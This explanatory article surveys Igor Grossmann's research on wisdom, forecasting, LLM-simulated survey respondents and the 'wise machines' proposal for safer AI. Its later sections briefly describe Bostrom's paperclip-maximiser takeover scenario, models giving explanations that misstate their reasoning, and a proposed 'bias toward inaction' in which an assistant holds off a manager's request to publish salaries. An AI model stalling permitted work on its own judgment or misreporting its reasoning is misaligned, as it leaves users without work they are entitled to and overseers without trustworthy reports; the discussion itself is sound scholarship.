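# Igor Grossmann on wise machines, AI metacognition and AI in social science

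## Who is Igor Grossmann, and what does he mean by wisdom?

Igor Grossmann is a professor of psychology at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He studies what wisdom consists of, how to measure it, and why people reason more wisely in some situations than in others. He directs the university's Wisdom and Culture Lab and led the researchers who drew up the common wisdom model, a consensus account from 2020. Since 2023 he has also written about artificial intelligence, both as a tool for social scientists and as a technology that might need wisdom.

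Grossmann (2026) writes in *Wisdom is easier when it's someone else's problem* that he has worked in his field for two decades. The essay appeared in his Substack newsletter, No Easy Answers, with a transcript of On Wisdom, the podcast he hosts with Charles Cassidy. He also founded the Forecasting Collaborative, which tests how well social scientists predict social change, and in 2023 he led an article in *Science* on what large language models could do for social research. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to make it helpful and safe. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a pretrained model behaves, for instance to reduce biased answers. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its users or designers intend.

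Grossmann's other main work on AI concerns the machines themselves. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI has grown smarter without growing wiser. They take their idea of wisdom from research on people, and they expect better metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, to make AI more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe. The paper began as a 2024 preprint and appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, with Grossmann as senior author and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell among the co-authors.

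### Measuring wise reasoning

The problems that call for wisdom rarely have an agreed answer, so researchers score how a person reasons. Johnson and colleagues describe a typical task, in which participants read about a social dilemma, or a choice between options that seem impossible to compare, and reflect on what should happen next. Raters then score the reflections against set criteria. Grossmann's studies have used four: recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, looking for a compromise, considering other people's perspectives, and seeing that events may change or unfold in several ways. A participant who asks what each side in a quarrel knows, and sketches two ways it might end, would score higher than one who declares one side simply wrong.

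Questionnaires are quicker, and many researchers use them. In the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom*, Grossmann (2024) warns that people may describe themselves in flattering terms, and that questions without a context cannot show whether a strategy fits a situation. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Grossmann helped to develop, addresses the second problem by tying its 21 items to one conflict, but it still relies on people's own ratings. According to the developers' figures, cited in *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026), scores on the scale correlate at 0.48 over two years and at 0.19 to 0.39 with other measures of wisdom. Even at 0.39, two measures share only about 15 percent of their variance, so a high score on one is a poor guide to the score on the other.

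### Solomon's paradox

The biblical King Solomon was famous for his good advice but managed his own affairs badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) ran three experiments with 693 people to test whether this failing is common.

For the first, they recruited 104 University of Michigan students who were in relationships. They randomly assigned 51 to imagine that their own partner had cheated on them, and 53 to imagine that a friend's partner had cheated on the friend. The students thought about how the relationship would develop and then answered questions on the four criteria. Most answers were self-ratings, such as how important it was to search for a compromise. Judges who did not know which version a student had received counted the different outcomes the student foresaw. Students who thought about a friend scored one standard deviation higher on the combined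 measure.

The second experiment, with 120 students, added self-distancing, the practice of viewing one's own situation as an outsider would. Some students thought about the infidelity in the first person ("Why am I feeling this way?"). Others used names and third-person pronouns, so a student called Anna would ask, "Why is Anna feeling this way?" Students who thought about their own betrayal in the first person reasoned less wisely than those who considered a friend's, but self-distancing largely removed this difference.

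In the third experiment, 469 American adults, aged either 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, considered a betrayal involving friends or family. Older people showed the same gap as younger ones and reasoned no more wisely about personal conflicts. Self-distancing helped again, but this time a gap of borderline statistical significance remained (p = 0.07).

The evidence for the gap is better than the evidence that distancing closes it. When Grossmann and Kross pooled the second and third experiments, they found a remaining difference of 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. That interval includes large differences in either direction, so their subtitle's claim that self-distancing "eliminates" the asymmetry is too strong. The measure is also open to question. In the third experiment, participants rated how certain they were of their answers. This looks like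 a direct test of humility, but the ratings were almost unrelated to the other items, and Grossmann and Kross dropped them from the analysis.

Later work points to a smaller effect. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 samples from six studies and found an average gap of 0.32 standard deviations. The gap was 0.61 with questions like those of 2014 and 0.23 with the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. Smaller samples gave larger gaps, a common sign of unpublished null results, but Lin and colleagues had too few studies to check for that. The gap may also depend on culture. Cheng and colleagues found gaps of 0.16 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in two American samples, and of 0.05 and 0.03 in two Chinese ones. In the first comparison, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

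People reason less wisely about their own quarrels than about a friend's, even though they know far more about their own. Even a small gap of this kind is a problem for the view that wisdom is the same as knowledge. *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* lists the gap among the reasons to think that wisdom varies with the situation.

### The common wisdom model

The Berlin wisdom model, which dominated the field in the 1990s, centres on knowledge. Paul Baltes and others at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who developed it, defined wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. A wise person knows a great deal, for instance about human nature, and also understands that values differ, that context matters and that much remains uncertain. Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory starts from the aim of wisdom. In the summary by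 Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (*Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, 2021), a wise person applies tacit knowledge, guided by values, to balance their own interests, other people's and those of the wider world for the common good.

Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, looked for what such accounts share. They surveyed scientists who study wisdom and related subjects, and in July 2019 a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to discuss their disagreements. This work led them to define wisdom as "the morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving".

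The first half of the definition is perspectival metacognition, the part of metacognition that coordinates several viewpoints. A University of Waterloo press release lists its four strategies: staying humble about one's own knowledge, adapting to context, engaging several viewpoints and trying to balance them. The second half is a set of moral aspirations: a sense of shared humanity, a focus on the common good and the pursuit of truth.

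Unlike the Berlin model, the common model does not require expert knowledge of life, so ordinary people can reason wisely some of the time. It is closer to Sternberg's theory but treats balancing interests as one strategy among several.

The journal printed the model with nine critical commentaries. Judith Glück, a psychologist who has studied wisdom for over twenty years, wrote one of them, *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (Glück, 2020). She accepted both halves of the model as central to wisdom but argued that they describe wise reasoning and leave out much of what wise behaviour requires. She gave herself as an example, saying she can write an answer to a life problem that raters would score as wise, and still want to yell and slam doors in a family conflict. She argued that people also need empathy and control of their emotions to act wisely. In a 2010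 survey, 30 wisdom experts rated both at 8 or more out of 9 for importance, yet neither is a named component of the common model. Glück suspected that the search for common ground had filtered them out. Even Monika Ardelt, a co-author of the common model, includes compassion in her own theory, which treats wisdom as a personality type with three dimensions.

Grossmann disputes the personality view but partly agrees with Glück. In his 2024 entry he describes wisdom as "not a fixed trait" and asks whether it belongs only to a person or also to the person's surroundings. *Wisdom reconsidered* (2025), a year-long study of North Americans, partly supports him. It found that features of wisdom behave more like processes that shift with context than like stable traits. Grossmann is closer to Glück on emotion. In the same entry he lists emotional intelligence, alongside wise reasoning, among the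 core concepts of wisdom, and says that wise people regulate their emotions. He also comes close to Glück's distinction between reasoning and behaviour in his recent essay, where he writes that a wiser perspective does not guarantee that people will use it when they need it.

The moral half has proved less stable. Kristjánsson and colleagues found it vague, and noted that Grossmann himself had called it "underspecified". Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann (2025), in *The moral blueprint is not necessary for STEM wisdom*, go further and question whether wisdom needs a moral foundation. In one argument, they take folk theorems (game theory results about people who deal with each other repeatedly) to show that balancing short-term and long-term goals can produce helpful behaviour without a moral blueprint. This is true, but folk theorems also allow uncooperative outcomes, so they show that cooperation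 is possible but not that it will happen.

### Wisdom as a way to handle intractable problems

The wise-machines paper also leaves morality out of its definition of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues define wisdom by its function, as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems. They acknowledge that most theories make concern for others central, and suggest that serving the common good may often be the most effective policy even for a self-interested person. Leaving morality out is convenient for AI because engineers could try to build these abilities without first agreeing on a list of values.

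A problem is intractable when calculation cannot settle it. The paper names seven ways in which this can happen, shown here with simple illustrations.

| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Money against a bond between siblings |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the person wants | Having a first child |
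| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | The long-run effects of a new technology |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start have large effects | The weather a month from now |
| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | A market whose customers change their habits |
| Out of distribution | The case lies far outside past experience | A patient unlike any the doctor has treated |
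| Computationally explosive | The best answer would take too much computing | The perfect move in a chess position |

This list is broad enough to include chess, though few people would call a chess champion wise for playing well. Johnson and colleagues describe a narrower use for perspectival metacognition, in social problems that require coordinating several partly incompatible standpoints. Their definition of the problem therefore covers more cases than the remedy they emphasise.

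People approach intractable problems with object-level strategies, which are ways of producing a candidate answer. Some are heuristics (rules of thumb), such as "prioritize family relationships". Others are narratives, in which a person uses causes and analogies to build a story of how things will go. Still others are formal procedures, such as a medical risk score. These strategies use different information, so they often produce conflicting answers. Even the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" give opposite advice, and neither includes a rule for when to follow it.

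Metacognition guides the choice between them. Johnson and colleagues expand the common model's four metacognitive strategies to six. The first three mainly concern knowledge, and the other three have a social side.

- Intellectual humility: being aware of what one does and does not know.
- Scenario flexibility: considering the different ways a situation could unfold.
- Context adaptability: spotting what makes a situation like or unlike others.
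- Epistemic deference: being willing to defer to someone else's expertise.
- Perspective seeking: drawing on several points of view.
- Viewpoint balancing: recognising and integrating conflicting interests.

These strategies have three functions. Seeking inputs means getting the information that an object-level strategy needs. For example, a political consultant who imagines how a candidate might lose must first check the facts behind the scenario. Resolving conflicts means choosing a strategy when several conflict. Monitoring outcomes means checking that the result makes sense. For example, a mother who usually tells her quarrelling children to compromise should reconsider if one child is exploiting the other.

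The paper's fullest example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. She has plenty of object-level strategies, including risk-scoring algorithms and her own clinical judgment. She first shows intellectual humility by recognising that they do not fit this case. She then consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, which is perspective seeking and gives her another possible answer. The rules of thumb "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" now conflict. Before choosing, Daphne shows context adaptability by considering whether something unusual about this patient limits how far the colleague's expertise applies. She adopts the colleague's view only after this check, an act of epistemic deference.

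The order matters, because a doctor who deferred to every colleague would be no wiser than one who never listened. A doctor needs context adaptability to judge when to defer, and it is also the hardest step to write down as a rule. Daphne's case is easier than many in one way, because the patient's illness has a cause and later tests may show whether she was right to defer. The mother of the quarrelling children may never find out whether her advice was right.

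## Can AI help social scientists study people and predict social change?

Before he wrote about AI, Grossmann tested how well social scientists predict social change. Predicting it is an intractable problem because public opinion keeps shifting and nobody can list every event that might affect it. Governments and journalists still ask experts what will happen next, assuming that people who can explain social trends can also predict them.

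### How well social scientists predict

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reported two forecasting tournaments. In the first, 86 teams received monthly American data from January 2017 to March 2020 and chose which of 12 series to forecast for the 12 months from May 2020. Three series tracked life satisfaction and positive and negative emotion on Twitter, and three tracked support for each main party and political polarisation. The other six measured explicit and implicit bias about Asian Americans, African Americans, and women and careers. The teams made 359 forecasts, and 802 members of the public made forecasts from the same data. In the second tournament, six months later, 120 teams received newer data and made 546 forecasts for the remaining six months.

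The organisers scored each forecast by its mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average size of the forecast's errors ÷ average size of the month-to-month changes in the past data

MASE divides a forecast's average error by the average error of a very simple method, which predicts that next month will be the same as this month. Suppose support for a party has been 40, 42, 41 and 44 percent. The monthly changes are 2, 1 and 3 points, an average of 2. A team forecasts 45 percent for each of the next three months, and the real figures are 48, 49 and 50. Its errors are 3, 4 and 5 points, an average of 4, so its MASE is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Lower scores are better, and the median in an earlier large forecasting competition was 1.76.

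A score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a poor forecast, because the simple method forecasts only one month ahead and the teams had to forecast up to a year ahead. It is more informative to compare the teams with other methods of forecasting the same months. The organisers used three: the average of past values, a random walk (which adds random changes like those in the past data to the latest value) and a straight line fitted to past data. The scientists beat all three in only 1 of 12 domains in the first tournament, explicit bias about gender and careers, and in 5 of 12 in the second, all of them measures of racial or gender bias. Beating all three is a demanding test, and the scientists beat the average of the three in 3 domains in the first tournament and 7 in the second. But when they forecast polarisation in the second tournament, their error was about twice that of the straight line.

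The scientists were also no more accurate than the public overall. They were significantly more accurate in four domains, but in a further analysis the evidence of an advantage was substantial only for life satisfaction.

The more accurate teams used past data instead of relying on theory or intuition alone, and they preferred simpler statistical models. They also tended to span several disciplines and to include people who had published on the topic or entered a forecasting tournament before. The effects were small, with simpler models and tournament experience each accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in accuracy, and teams with these traits may have differed in other ways. A team's confidence in its forecast did not predict its accuracy, which suggests that the teams generally lacked intellectual humility.

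The pandemic limits what we can conclude from these results. Many teams started from the latest figures they had, just before many of the series jumped. Their forecasts were therefore worse for the first six months (an average MASE of 3.16) than for the next six (2.59), even though the first six were closer in time. Teams that entered both tournaments did better on the same later months once they had seen data from the pandemic. A shock of this size adds error to every forecast and can hide differences in skill, so social scientists might do better in calmer years. However, the organisers chose these series because existing theories linked them to disease or isolation, so the pandemic was a chance for those theories to prove useful. In the first tournament, forecasts made without data were still no better than the public's.

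### What language models might add

In June 2023, Grossmann, Feinberg and four colleagues published a two-page article in *Science*, *AI and the transformation of social science research*. The four included Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for his studies of expert forecasting. The group suggested that LLMs might eventually forecast better than people by combining opposing views. A model would first have to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by presenting a position so well that nobody could tell its account from a real supporter's. It could then argue both sides of a question, such as whether nuclear deterrence is stable, and use both arguments to estimate what will happen.

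Most of the article is about studying people. A simulated participant is a language model that takes part in a survey or experiment in place of a person. The researcher gives the model a description of a person, such as their age, income and politics, then asks it the questions, and repeats this for a whole sample. Grossmann and his co-authors thought such samples might be more diverse than the groups researchers usually recruit. They saw the most promise in research that would be dangerous or impractical with real people, such as studies of online sexual predators or life during space travel. At a minimum, they wrote, simulations could suggest hypotheses for researchers to confirm with people.

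LLMs could also improve agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many interacting individuals. These individuals usually follow fixed rules, such as "share a story if two friends have shared it". An LLM could instead read the story and decide whether to share it. Researchers could then test whether asking the simulated individuals about a story's accuracy slows the spread of misinformation. In experiments with real people, an LLM could play the confederate, someone who poses as an ordinary participant but follows the researcher's instructions.

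Researchers have since tried several of these ideas. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a simulation of social media with one million LLM agents. *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* takes up the idea of LLM confederates and notes that earlier artificial confederates played only limited roles. *Closing the Empirical Loop* (2026) describes an automated experimenter, a system that designed, ran and wrote up an online psychology experiment with 288 human participants in about 17 hours, not counting data collection. But running a large simulation is much easier than showing that it behaves like a real society, and the *Science* article gives several reasons to doubt that it would.

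### Bias, validity and open models

The article calls the first problem the "scientist-humanist dilemma". A psychologist who studies prejudice in hiring needs simulated managers who are as prejudiced as real ones. Developers have good ethical reasons to fine-tune models against prejudice, but if they succeed, the simulated managers will be fairer than the real ones and the study's results will be wrong.

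The second is a trade-off between two kinds of validity. A study has internal validity if it can show what caused its result, and external validity if the result holds outside the study. Grossmann and his co-authors expected future LLMs trained on very varied text to have high external validity. But nobody can say exactly why such a model gives a particular answer, so its internal validity is poor. A small model trained on controlled data is easier to interpret but less likely to generalise.

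The third warning comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows on a wall and take them for reality. LLMs learn from what people have written about human life, which includes many popular but mistaken ideas about why people act as they do. If most writers believe that a large pay rise brings lasting happiness, a simulated participant may report that it does, whether or not real people would.

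To address the first problem and the secrecy of commercial models, Grossmann and his co-authors asked for open models and for access to models before fine-tuning. In the University of Waterloo press release *AI could replace humans in social science research*, co-author Dawn Parker said that everyone should be able to inspect, test and modify the algorithms and "ideally data".

Open weights and open training data solve different problems. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can rerun the same version years later. A company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only online. With the training data, researchers can check what a model learned from, including whether the data included the survey results it is supposed to predict. Meta released the weights of LLaMA, one of the article's examples of an open model, but not the training dataset. In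 2026 researchers can likewise download the weights of the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models but not their full training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its OLMo models, along with versions from before fine-tuning.

### How closely models imitate people

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, covering political opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality. The models had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that gives every answer an equal share scores 0. For example, if 70 percent of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, an equal split misses by 20 points. A model that predicts 58 percent misses by 12 points, which is 40 percent less error, so it scores about 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and most scored below 20.

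These models date from 2025 or earlier. Scores rose with model size and with performance on a test of broad knowledge, so current models may well do better. Longer reasoning did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it, at 39.46.

The results support part of the argument about fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after fine-tuning to follow instructions. Fine-tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss on the most divisive questions. Even the best models did very badly on datasets about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, traits that developers train models to avoid. Overall, though, larger models improved with fine-tuning. The biggest Qwen2.5 model's score rose from 13.34 to 27.61, although part of that gain may come from the method, because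 the researchers asked fine-tuned models to state percentages but took the other models' predictions from their internal probabilities. Access to versions from before fine-tuning is therefore most useful to researchers who study disagreement or unpopular views. Openness also came with weaker predictions, as the best OLMo model scored only 19.80.

A model may do well on old surveys because its training data included the results. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* by registering their predictions before anyone had answered. They built 1,271 simulated participants from people who had taken a 2025 survey in the Baltimore area, giving GPT-4.1 each person's background and earlier answers. The model then answered 22 new questions from the 2026 survey, which 1,161 residents later completed.

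The simulation ranked the questions well by their average answer, with a correlation of 0.71 between the predicted and actual rankings. Two simple statistical methods reached only 0.22 and 0.19. The simulation also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88) and Black from White residents (0.68). It was poor at predicting which questions would get the most varied answers (0.31), and its simulated residents agreed with one another more than real ones did. Its ranking of differences between conservatives and liberals barely matched the actual one (0.08), but those differences were small, and even the rankings from two random halves of the human sample were only weakly correlated (0.35).

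Good rankings did not guarantee good estimates. The simulated residents walked a few times a week on average, whereas the real ones walked a few times a month. A researcher could use this method to choose survey questions but would still need people to answer them. This is close to the minimum use that the *Science* article proposed. When Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned the model on an earlier year's survey answers, it ranked variation better (0.44). Training a model on real answers can therefore restore some of the variety that other training removes.

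Simulations have done worse when tested as replacements for polls. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that "digital twins", simulated participants modelled on particular people, estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

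In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that AI estimates were off by 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, and by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models did not solve the problem. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but larger errors on less commonly polled questions are what one would expect if models partly repeat published polls.

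LLMs may imitate people better when they have more information about each person. In one study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to an LLM. The LLM's answers to a standard survey matched the participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. But this method needs a long interview with every person the model imitates, so it does little to help researchers reach people they cannot recruit.

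### The objection from generalisability

Psychologists have long worried that they study too narrow a range of people, and Grossmann and his co-authors hoped that simulated participants would help. The psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist of science Lisa Messeri argue in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025) that simulated participants could make the problem worse. They fear that researchers will mistake a model's imitation of many groups for evidence about those groups, and will believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. They described the danger of AI in science more generally as "producing more while understanding less" in an interview with Scientific American.

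Grossmann and his colleagues anticipated much of this in their *Science* article. They wrote that models must accurately reflect different groups, that training data may under-represent minorities, and that written culture gives a limited view of behaviour. They also described conventional studies as biased, which is a fair reply to anyone who compares simulations with an ideal sample. But they still expected LLMs to reduce concerns about generalisability, and the evidence so far doesn't support that. When Hu and colleagues asked models to imitate a specific group instead of a whole population, scores fell by 9.91 points for groups defined by religious practice and by 4.97 for political groups, against 1.24 for gender. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the usual loss is probably smaller, but those are also the questions for which a researcher most needs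 a diverse sample.

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, accepts their criticism of replacing participants with LLMs but argues that LLMs can also help researchers study more kinds of people. The Baltimore study is an example, because the model helped choose the questions and residents answered them.

The two sides agree about open models. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, cites the *Science* article as an example of optimism about AI, but also asks researchers to use open-source models with transparent documentation, because companies hide their training data and change their models without notice. Open models would let researchers find what the training data miss about people, but someone would still have to study the people left out to fill those gaps.

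### Bots in online surveys

Grossmann and his co-authors also predicted that LLMs would probably ruin online crowdworking platforms, where many social scientists recruit participants. Bots would do simple tasks as well as people, and researchers would be unable to tell the bots' written answers from human ones.

This has not happened yet, according to the best available figures. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), a blog post, summarises a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey platforms. A detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent as probably not human, and it caught all 125 surveys that the researchers had AI chatbots complete. The researchers have ties to Prolific, which recruits survey participants and built the tool. The tool may also miss bots designed to avoid detection, so the true share could be higher.

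Surveys that anyone can join give people a financial incentive to cheat. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five bot accounts, each taking 200 of these surveys a day at $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, which limits each member to one account and sends out fewer than two surveys a month on average, the same person could make about $22 a month.

Screening out bogus survey respondents is difficult even without AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) describes a test of three screening methods on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people. None reliably solved the problem, and matching people to voter records increased the error by removing genuine participants. The bogus respondents included careless and dishonest people as well as any bots, so the study cannot show how common AI answers are, but it suggests that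 survey firms will struggle if the bots improve.

### AI against human forecasters

Tetlock made a bolder prediction in the Waterloo press release: "Large language models will revolutionize human-based forecasting in the next 3 years." He also gave a 90 percent chance that it would not make sense for people "unassisted by AIs" to offer probabilities in serious policy debates. The release came out a day after the *Science* article, which CTV News' *Use of AI in social sciences* dates to June 15, 2023, so the three years ended in June 2026.

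In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and compared the models' answers with the site's combined human forecast. Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the human crowd scored 0.084.

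Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the answers. Spiro therefore removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The models' scores then worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, and the crowd's to 0.100. This filter is harsh because it also removes questions that were simply easy, but the crowd scored better than the models with or without it.

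The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging forecasts works best when errors differ and cancel out, so using three of these models was little better than using one. This weakens the hope that LLMs will forecast well by combining opposing views, because a model can describe both sides of a debate and still make the same error when estimating who is right.

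None of this settles Tetlock's prediction. The models were old by the deadline, and Spiro tested them alone, whereas Tetlock's claim was about people who use AI and people who do not. A fair test would give both groups the same policy questions, let one group use models from mid-2026, and compare their scores. A clear advantage for people with AI would support the claim that forecasting without it makes little sense, but it might not settle whether there had been a revolution, because Tetlock did not define what would count as one.

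## Why would wisdom make AI safer, and does the argument hold?

Johnson and colleagues argue that wisdom helps people cope with intractable problems, that AI increasingly faces such problems, and that better metacognition would therefore help AI too. Their paper is an opinion article and reports no new experiments, so the case for wise machines depends on how far the comparison between people and AI holds.

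### From preprint to journal

Eleven researchers from psychology, computer science and behavioural science wrote the paper. Johnson and Grossmann, both psychologists at Waterloo, are the corresponding authors. The group released the preprint in November 2024 and revised it for the journal.

The published 2026 version is more cautious than the 2024 one. In the 2024 abstract, Johnson and colleagues traced AI's shortcomings to "one overarching failure: AI systems lack wisdom". They offered wise AI as an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values, and wrote later in the paper that alignment "may not be a feasible or even desirable engineering goal". In the published version, they still blame weak metacognition for AI's main failures, but recommend wise social interaction "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment", as a way to achieve alignment's goals. A developer who accepted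 the 2024 version might drop work on alignment, but could accept the 2026 version and add to that work instead.

Warwick Business School's announcement, *Coding wisdom*, describes the paper as the first to propose realistic ways of building wisdom into AI, although the paper cites a 2024 article called "Engineered wisdom for learning machines". The announcement also says wiser AI would be safer because it would align more closely with human values, which is almost the opposite of what the 2024 abstract proposed.

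The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems increasingly face intractable problems, as people do.
2. People handle these problems with object-level strategies, and use metacognition to choose between the strategies and check the results.
3. Current AI is weak at this kind of metacognition.
4. That weakness underlies AI's failures in robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety.
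5. Metacognition would do for AI what it does for people.
6. Therefore, better metacognition would make AI more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe.

Most of the doubt concerns premises 4 and 5. AI could lack metacognition and also fail in these four ways without the lack causing the failures. For example, a model with billions of weights is hard to explain no matter how well it monitors its own thinking. Premise 5 is an analogy that is more convincing for some of the benefits than for others.

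### The four benefits

Robustness means working well in unfamiliar conditions. A system can fall short by giving very different answers to similar questions, consistently erring in one direction, or doing worse on new kinds of input. A wise model advising a bank on loans would detect that it had treated two nearly identical applicants differently and check whether anything justified this. It would also check whether its training data left out some kinds of applicant, and lower its confidence when assessing an unfamiliar kind of business.

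People do all of this when they reason well, but they can often remember or find out where a belief came from. A language model normally can't look through its training data, so it would have to infer what was missing. The analogy works best for confidence, because any system that can distinguish familiar cases from unfamiliar ones can ask for help before it makes a serious mistake.

Explainability is harder. Nobody can easily see why an AI system gave a particular answer, and Johnson and colleagues hope that a system with better metacognition could report its reasons. That depends on how people report their own reasons, which psychologists disagree about. On the classical view, people observe their own thinking, so Daphne, the cardiologist, can truthfully say afterwards that she consulted her colleague because she did not understand the case. On the other view, which co-author Nick Chater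 defends in his book *The Mind Is Flat*, people look at what they have done and infer a plausible story about why, because there are no hidden reasons to observe.

Better introspection would give more faithful explanations if the classical view is right, but if Chater is right, the most anyone can hope for is a useful story. For example, if a bank's model gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, the bank can require it to apply the same rule to later applications. But an inspector who suspects discrimination needs the real cause. The published paper also acknowledges evidence that current models make up explanations that don't match their actual reasoning.

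To cooperate, agents must understand each other, exchange information they can trust, and make promises they will keep. People have object-level strategies for each. Even young children judge a speaker by past accuracy and conflicts of interest. Metacognition helps when these signs conflict, as when an adviser has an excellent record but earns a commission on the sale. It also helps people judge whether they can follow a complicated argument and what the other side is capable of.

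The analogy is weakest for promises. People keep promises partly to avoid guilt or a damaged reputation, and each side knows this about the other. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not share the emotions behind this. Without them, an AI could understand why a promise matters and still have nothing to lose by breaking it.

The paper separates everyday safety failures from catastrophic ones. Everyday failures include a badly made surgical robot, incompetent tax advice and a biased parole algorithm. A system able to identify its own weak points and monitor its performance could recognise risky moments and hand over to a person. This is the most convincing of the claimed benefits because it requires only that the system's confidence match its accuracy.

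The catastrophic case is different. Its standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI, whose goal is to make paper clips. It turns the whole Earth into them and kills anyone who gets in its way. Its designers left everything else they cared about out of its goal, and it is too powerful to stop. Johnson and colleagues reply that people use common sense to fill in unspoken assumptions, and that a wise AI could do the same. However, a human employee told to "make more paper clips" understands that the boss wants the planet to survive, and also wants it to survive.

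### Strategies instead of values

Alignment is a conceptual problem as well as a technical one, because somebody must decide what to align AI to. People disagree about whether a chatbot should always give accurate information or avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Cultures and religions differ over how to weigh happiness against liberty. Even people who want to increase well-being must choose between average well-being, total well-being and the good of the whole biosphere. In the 2024 version, Johnson and colleagues added that most leading AI companies are in the United States and represent only a narrow part of it.

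Even if people agreed on which values to give AI, those values might be wrong. People now condemn institutions that earlier generations accepted. An AI with values fixed in one of those earlier periods would have defended those institutions, and an AI aligned to present values could likewise hold back moral progress. Johnson and colleagues want people and AI to keep moving towards what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

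They therefore propose aligning AI to good ways of reasoning. Their example is a bias toward inaction, where the AI does not carry out an action that might cause harm according to one of several conflicting norms. The AI needs metacognition to find out what the conflicting norms are and to avoid being too sure that an action is harmless. For instance, if a manager asked an AI assistant to publish staff salaries, it would recognise that some people value openness about pay and others value privacy, and it would wait.

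The objection about whose values to use applies less to a more modest kind of alignment, in which an AI pursues its users' goals without any theory of the good life. That is all the paper's glossary requires of alignment. Herd, an alignment researcher, thinks developers are more likely to aim for AI that follows instructions than for AI with human values, because it seems easier. He also warns that such AI would let selfish people seize control, which leaves the hard question of who may give the instructions.

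### AI within institutions

Societies already face an alignment problem among people, and they deal with it partly through institutions such as governments and markets, which let people with different interests live together without first agreeing on values. Johnson and colleagues suggest treating AI as a new kind of agent within these institutions, in addition to making it reason wisely. In 2024 they wrote that safety might depend at least as much on limiting AI's power within institutions as on aligning its goals.

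Grossmann has since developed the institutional side of this argument for human communities. In *A wiser society, one person at a time?*, Grossmann (2026) recalls that he and his podcast co-host asked leading behavioural scientists how to change communities so that society makes wiser decisions. Most suggested ways to improve individuals. He calls the idea that improving individuals makes society wiser "trickle-up wisdom" and thinks it is often mistaken, because what is good for each member may be bad for the group.

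His own laboratory is one of his examples. As a new professor, he focused on students' individual performance, and the students began to compete and hide their difficulties. They were studying intellectual humility, yet they found it hard to admit their mistakes or point out his. He spent years repairing the damage, partly by giving credit for help and criticism and by holding informal meetings for half-finished ideas.

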